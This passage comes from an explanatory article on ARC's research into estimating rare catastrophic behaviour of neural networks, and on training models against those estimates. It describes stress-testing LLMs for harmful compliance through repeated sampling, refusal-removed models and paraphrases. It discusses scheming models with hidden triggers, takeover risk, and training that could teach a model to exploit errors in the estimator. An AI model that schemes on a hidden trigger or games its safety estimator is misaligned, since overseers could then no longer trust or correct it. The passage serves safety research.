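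QLD's raw estimates are usually too high, especially for the rarest events, so its ranking against GA-AMLS depends on the penalty. GA-AMLS is closer to the truth on average but has more severe underestimates, so it does better than QLD at α = 1.5 (narrowly at 2 layers) and worse at α = 2. QLD sometimes underestimates too. On hexadecimal text at 2 layers, its average loss at α = 2 is about 14,600, which overestimates alone could not produce, because even a billionfold overestimate gives a loss of only about 20.

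Parulekar and Liu suggest using a method that errs high for auditing catastrophic risks and a less biased one where false alarms are a bigger concern. But ARC wants to tell a deceptive model from an honest one, and estimates that are too high for both could hide the difference.

GA-AMLS also took over 300 times as long per token as QLD and three to seven times as long as the importance sampling methods. Its lead is largest on the rarest tokens, but it is also least certain there because the ground truth is noisy. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ turns up only about four times in 2³² runs, so its measured probability is typically off by about half. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the least reliable measurements, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD at every model size under the symmetric penalty. It stayed ahead on rare tokens with at least 50 recorded examples.

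### Larger models and full answers

All these results concern a single token that a very small model chooses deterministically, given a string of independently drawn tokens unlike anything a user would type. This simple setting makes billions of reference runs feasible. Research on larger models has mostly used realistic prompts and full answers but addressed a different question.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how dangerous the worst query will be among the many that a deployed model receives. A model that samples its words at random may refuse a request 9,999 times and comply once, so each query has its own probability of producing the bad behavior. Jones and colleagues measure this probability p for a small set of queries, take the ten highest values, and fit a straight line relating −ln(−ln p) to the logarithm of the number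 of queries. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves with this tenfold increase in queries, and the straight line means it halves again with each further tenfold increase, so the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ for 100,000.

The tests asked Claude models from 2024 how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true worst case 86% of the time. Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little computation, but a smaller test that sampled whole answers also gave accurate forecasts. The method assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries. Like GLD, it can also miss a separate mechanism that responds only to a rare trigger.

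ARC makes the input random and fixes the way the model answers. Angell and colleagues instead fix the query and estimate how often the model's random answers to it are harmful. They first show that single answers are misleading. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next token, but it complied at least once with 74% of them when they sampled 10,000 answers to each.

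Importance sampling over answers reduces the number of samples needed. It draws answers from an unsafe version of the same model, made by adding a vector to the model's activations that pushes it away from refusing. Blending this version with the original, or switching back to the original after the first few tokens, can keep the harmful answers close to ones the original would write. After the usual reweighting, the estimates matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴.

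Rewording a request could change the estimated probability of a harmful answer by many orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, a harmless-looking paraphrase raised the estimate from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³. However, the brute-force check used only 10,000 answers per query and left out queries for which it found no harmful answer, so it can confirm estimates down to about 10⁻⁴ but not one of 10⁻¹². Angell and colleagues suggest combining their estimates for single queries with methods like Wu and Hilton's that cover a distribution of queries, which would bring the work closer to ARC's question.

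Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, also fix the prompt, but estimate the whole distribution of a numerical property of the answer. They use TinyStories-8M, a model that writes children's stories, and one property they measure is how hard the text is to read. A random walk repeatedly cuts a story at some point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result, favoring extreme scores. Reweighting then recovers the original probabilities. For about the same number of generated tokens, this reached events orders of magnitude rarer than direct sampling could. In the far tail, doubling the length of the walk still changed some estimates substantially, so Dorman and colleagues trust them only to the right order of magnitude. The walk also needs a score that rises gradually toward the rare event, so a detector that returns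 0 for nearly every answer can't guide it. They acknowledge that such cases would need a smoother substitute score.

In a 2026 post, Pernice and Aranguri combine an unsafe model with extrapolation. They take Qwen 3 4B and a copy whose tendency to refuse has been removed, and sample each token using a weighted average of the two models' logits. As the original's weight increases, the blended model complies with harmful requests less often, and the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line. For example, if a blend with 50% of the original complies 10% of the time, one with 60% complies 1% of the time and one with 70% complies 0.1% of the time, extending the line gives a rate of one in a million for the original.

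One test checked whether the prediction could separate requests that the original model never complied with in 100,000 attempts from those it complied with at least once. The test included only requests with no compliance in 100 attempts. The prediction did as well as naive sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and it did better than importance sampling from the refusal-free copy. That importance sampling was a simpler version than Angell and colleagues', without their blending and switching. A method can also do well on this test by ranking requests correctly, so the result does not show that the predicted probabilities are accurate. The straight line was observed in one pair of models, and the method needs a variant in which the behavior is common. Developers can make such a variant for answering harmful requests, but for a deceptive model with an unknown trigger, they would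 not know which behavior to make common.

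## Estimating from the weights, and training against the estimate

ARC ultimately wants to estimate catastrophic risk so that developers can lower it. If the estimate changes smoothly with the model's weights, developers can reduce it with gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts the weights in small steps. In the scheme in ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), an adversary meanwhile adjusts the input distribution to raise the estimate, so the model has to improve on every distribution the adversary can find.

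With importance sampling, this would add little to what developers already do. Write f(x) for the chance that the model responds to input x with a catastrophe. The estimate from n inputs drawn from the substitute distribution q is

(1/n) Σ (p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)) · f(xᵢ),

and each training step moves the weights in the direction that shrinks this sum fastest. Inputs that the model already handles safely contribute almost nothing. The step therefore consists of correcting the model on the bad inputs that the search found, which, as Wu points out, is essentially adversarial training. If the search found no bad inputs, the estimate is zero and training has nothing to correct. An estimate like QLD's, by contrast, can be above zero without a single bad input, so lowering it could in principle remove failures that nobody has found.

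ARC uses a simple example to illustrate what such an estimate could achieve: a detector that flags an output only if three conditions all hold. Suppose each holds on one input in a million, and analysis of the network shows that they are independent. The probability of all three is then 10⁻¹⁸. Naive sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one case, but a tester who measures each condition separately needs at least about 3 million runs in total. With only a million runs per condition, there is about a three in four chance that at least one count is zero. With 100 million per condition, the estimate would typically be within about 17% of the truth, and naive sampling would need about a hundred billion times as many runs to match that accuracy. The reduction in runs comes entirely from knowing that the conditions are independent. As with Xu's 20 features, a hidden common cause would make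 the estimate far too low.

### Matching sampling

In 2025 ARC turned this idea into a general conjecture, the matching sampling principle. It holds that for any network architecture there is an estimator G that is at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation, provided that it receives a short explanation π of the network's structure. Write θ for the network's weights and M_θ(x) for its output, which could be 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. In about the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times, the estimator must achieve

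(G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² · Var[M_θ(x)],

where E is the average over random inputs and Var the variance. The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random runs. The explanation can be about as large as the network itself. ARC expects it to be just as incomprehensible to people, because only the estimator has to read it.

The inequality alone does not guarantee useful estimates for rare events. If a catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹² and the estimator has time for a million runs, the permitted error is 10⁻⁹. That is a thousand times the probability itself, so an estimator that always returned zero would satisfy the inequality.

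ARC therefore also requires the estimator to be mechanistic, meaning that it deduces the average from the network's structure. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Michael Winer of ARC, in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), describes the rule as never assuming that behavior you haven't seen resembles behavior you have. This caution is useful against a deceptive model. Suppose the explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs the estimator tries. Sampling would give an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would correct its estimate only for those 100 inputs and return 100/2ⁿ, where 2ⁿ is the number of possible inputs. It would return 1 only if the explanation gave a reason for the pattern.

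Some facts have no explanation. For example, a circuit might depend on only 10 of its input bits and happen to output 1 on 49% of the 1,024 combinations. The estimator then has to check combinations one by one, and if it has time for only 512, it will do only slightly better than sampling. The principle therefore requires only that the estimator match sampling. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling even in such cases will far outperform it on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

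An explanation could satisfy the inequality by simply stating the answer. ARC prevents this by splitting the input into a context c and a remainder x, and asking for the network's average output over x for a randomly chosen c. The estimator's squared error, averaged over contexts, must be no larger than sampling's. With a 100-bit context there are 2¹⁰⁰ answers, too many to list in a short explanation, so the explanation has to describe something about how the network works.

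An explanation is also useless if nobody can find it. Under the version of the principle that ARC calls "train and explain", every training algorithm has a corresponding explaining algorithm that takes at most a constant multiple of the training time. It would observe training and build the explanation as the network develops. If it took as long as training, the total computation would double. Winer argues that the explaining algorithm may need to observe training. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that the finished code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. Nobody could analyze a network scrambled this way after training, but an observer could have recorded each structure as it formed.

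### Random networks

ARC's clearest success so far is with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks that alternate between multiplying by a matrix of weights and applying a fixed function to each neuron. (The first author is Wilson Wu, not Gabriel Wu, who wrote the thesis.) The weights are random, the inputs are Gaussian, and the task is to estimate the average output of one particular network from its weights, without running it.

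Cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2022, carries a summary of the activations, made up of their cumulants, from layer to layer. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants measure how activations vary together in threes, beyond what the means and covariances imply, and so on. For a Gaussian, every cumulant above the second order is zero, so the higher-order cumulants describe how far the activations depart from a Gaussian.

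The calculation goes as follows:

1. The inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and no other nonzero cumulants.
2. Multiplying by a weight matrix W turns the means μ into Wμ and the covariances Σ into WΣWᵀ. A cumulant of order k needs k copies of W. This step is exact.
3. The usual fixed function, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. If a neuron's value is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its average after ReLU is μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ), where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ the area under it to the left of a point. With mean 0 and variance 1, the new mean is about 0.40 and the new variance about 0.34.
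4. The result is lopsided, since half the values are now zero. The method approximates ReLU by polynomials to work out the new cumulants up to some maximum order K, and drops the rest.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for each layer and returns the mean at the end.

Stopping at K = 2 means treating every layer as Gaussian. Dropping the higher orders adds little error in a wide random network because each neuron sums many weakly related values, which makes the sum approximately Gaussian. Random weights are also unlikely to make two layers perform the same computation, so Xu's objection that layer-by-layer methods miss such duplication matters little here.

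For a network of width n (n neurons per layer), the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ. The covariance between two different neurons shrinks as the network widens, but a neuron's own variance does not, so a rough approximation of the variance leaves an error that remains however wide the network is. Wu and colleagues therefore handle separately the quantities that involve the same neuron more than once. When they removed this correction and a related one, the error stopped falling with width.

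A compressed version of the method provably reaches a mean squared error of ε² in time proportional to n/ε², where n is the network's width. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², so the speedup is proportional to the width. The proof covers networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, and it applies only to fairly demanding accuracy targets (ε² of order 1/n² or smaller).

The experiments used ReLU networks of width 256. For the same number of arithmetic operations, the best versions of the method had about 1,000 times less error than sampling with 2 hidden layers and 10 to 100 times less with 4. With 8, they were less accurate than sampling once K reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo, a standard technique that spaces its inputs evenly, reduced sampling's error by at most a factor of about 10. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows with the number of layers L as (L/n)ᴷ.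 If so, going from 2 layers to 8 could raise the error 256-fold at K = 4. These comparisons count operations, and ARC's code, which has not been optimized, often takes longer to run than sampling does.

To test rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that returns 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, making the average output a small probability. With enough computation for 5,695 sampled runs, sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. The K = 3 method had a relative error under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower than that, around 2 in a million, and it beat every alternative they tried down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,700. These estimates didn't have to be corrected using known probabilities, unlike the adjusted scores in the 2025 language model tests. But the event was easy to estimate because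 it was the tail of a nearly bell-shaped distribution, and a random network contains nothing like a hidden mechanism that activates in a particular year.

### Trained networks

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so the "inductive step" would be to update the estimator after each step of training. ARC expects this to be much harder, because cumulant propagation tracks the simplest departures from a Gaussian, while training can make specific complicated ones matter most. The explanation would have to specify which ones the estimator should track.

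By late 2025 ARC had made partial progress on networks with two layers of weights and a very wide hidden layer, where only the second layer of weights is trained. ARC approximates such a network with a polynomial and uses the polynomial's coefficients as the explanation. It believes an algorithm could learn these coefficients as the network trains. The network's average output then depends on an infinite sum built from the coefficients. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, brute force can approximate the sum in the time allowed. For hidden layers that are large but not enormous, ARC was still looking for an efficient method.

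Small trained networks have also been hard to understand in full. ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand one with 32 parameters, but a substantial effort to understand one with 432 failed. Even for random networks, estimates still need improvement. In 2026 ARC announced a contest to improve them, with at least $100,000 in prizes, starting with networks that have 8 hidden layers. Contestants may use sampling if it works better.

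Wu and colleagues note that Fischer and colleagues trained against a mechanistic estimate before ARC did, in 2022. They used small models on tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits, and their estimates relied mainly on means and covariances. ARC's own research led to two further experiments. One, in Gabriel Wu's thesis, trained recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time, to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The networks had fewer than 100 parameters. Accuracy on sampled lists is a poor training target because a tiny change in the weights usually changes no answers, so the gradient is zero. Developers normally train on cross-entropy instead, a smooth score that rewards confidence in the right answer. Wu's method estimates accuracy over all possible lists from the network's weights. It represents the inputs as a mixture of Gaussians, splits each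 Gaussian in two wherever a neuron could be on or off, and keeps the 10,000 most likely pieces.

Wu took 16 networks already trained on cross-entropy and trained them further to raise their estimated accuracy. This usually improved their real accuracy, although training on a smoothed version of accuracy computed from samples usually improved it more. In one network, the estimate was consistently many percentage points too low, yet real accuracy rose as the estimate did, so an estimator can be a useful training target even if its absolute values are wrong. However, Wu designed this estimator specifically for the second-largest task.

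Wu and colleagues tried what they call mechanistic distillation, in which a small student network learns to imitate a teacher network. The teacher was a random network of width 16 and the student had width 8, both with 4 hidden layers. Training the student by gradient descent on the estimated difference between the two networks' outputs worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training with similar computation per step. This may be because the student stops being random as it learns, so the method's guarantees no longer apply. ARC wants to use training to make rare events rarer, but neither experiment tested this.

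### The full plan and its chances

Winer, who does not speak for all of ARC, describes how ARC hopes to put the pieces together. An algorithm would monitor training, detect structure as it forms and turn it into advice for a mechanistic estimator. The estimator would use this advice and a description of the inputs to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and developers would train the model until that probability was acceptably small. Winer says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single nontrivial example of finding structure, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". Winer adds that ARC has spent very little time on real-world data or on defining what the model should be aligned to.

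David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher who raised the RSA-2048 objection, doubts that low probability estimation can work at all. An example is the probability that ChatGPT, prompted with ten random words from an English dictionary, writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in countless unlikely ways, and Matolcsi sees no way to add up their probabilities. If ChatGPT can search the web as it writes, the probability also depends on what it finds.

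Matolcsi also doubts that a model's structure is enough to estimate how often real inputs will make it misbehave. Suppose a model misbehaves only on prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property occurs in 2 of every 10,000 prompts. If the properties were independent, the probability of all three would be 8 × 10⁻¹², but untrue prompts may well tend to be unkind too. That correlation comes from how people behave, and the model's weights may contain no information about it. ARC's usual answer is that an estimate need only be as good as the model's own knowledge. Matolcsi finds this reasonable for catching a scheming model, but thinks it gives up on predicting ordinary misbehavior, since a model has no information about how often it will be provoked. And if the aim is to extract a scheming model's own estimate of when it will have an opportunity to act, Matolcsi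 thinks that tracking distributions through the network is irrelevant, because the task is then extracting a model's knowledge, an older unsolved problem.

Training against the estimate might not need accurate probabilities, and Matolcsi thinks experiments with much simpler tools could be useful here. But the adversary would have to describe distributions in which every input looks realistic, and guess which distributions might lead to catastrophic outputs without knowing of any input that does. Training could also teach the model to exploit errors in the estimator instead of becoming safer.

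Winer notes that Matolcsi's posts predate most of ARC's recent progress. ARC now accepts learning about the inputs from samples, on the grounds that training may have shaped a model to fool people but nothing has shaped the outside world to do so. Only the analysis of the model has to be mechanistic. Sampling the inputs works for common patterns in the data but helps less with Matolcsi's three properties, because 10,000 prompts with two examples of each give almost no evidence of how often all three coincide. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi also calls "capacity allocation", or deciding how much of a limited explanation to spend on each part of a model's behavior, crucial and extremely hard. According to a later comment on that post, ARC's plan has become much more concrete and no longer seems to need it. The results for random networks show that mechanistic estimates can beat sampling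 on rare events, but they do not address the ChatGPT example. Winer's post was still the newest on ARC's blog in mid-November 2026, so ARC had not announced a solution for trained networks there.

Christiano had returned to ARC as executive director by late July 2026. He describes the plan as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that explaining what a network does is not much harder than training it to do it, which he gives less than even odds. Anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a simple class of randomly generated math problems by running the model, but nobody can yet work this out from its weights.

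He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently, to make this work with real-world data, and to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. He still considers the work worthwhile because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and he thinks ARC's approach is the most promising single backup. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

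There may not be much time for this research. In a November 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. He also thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months of his return, or by about mid-2027.
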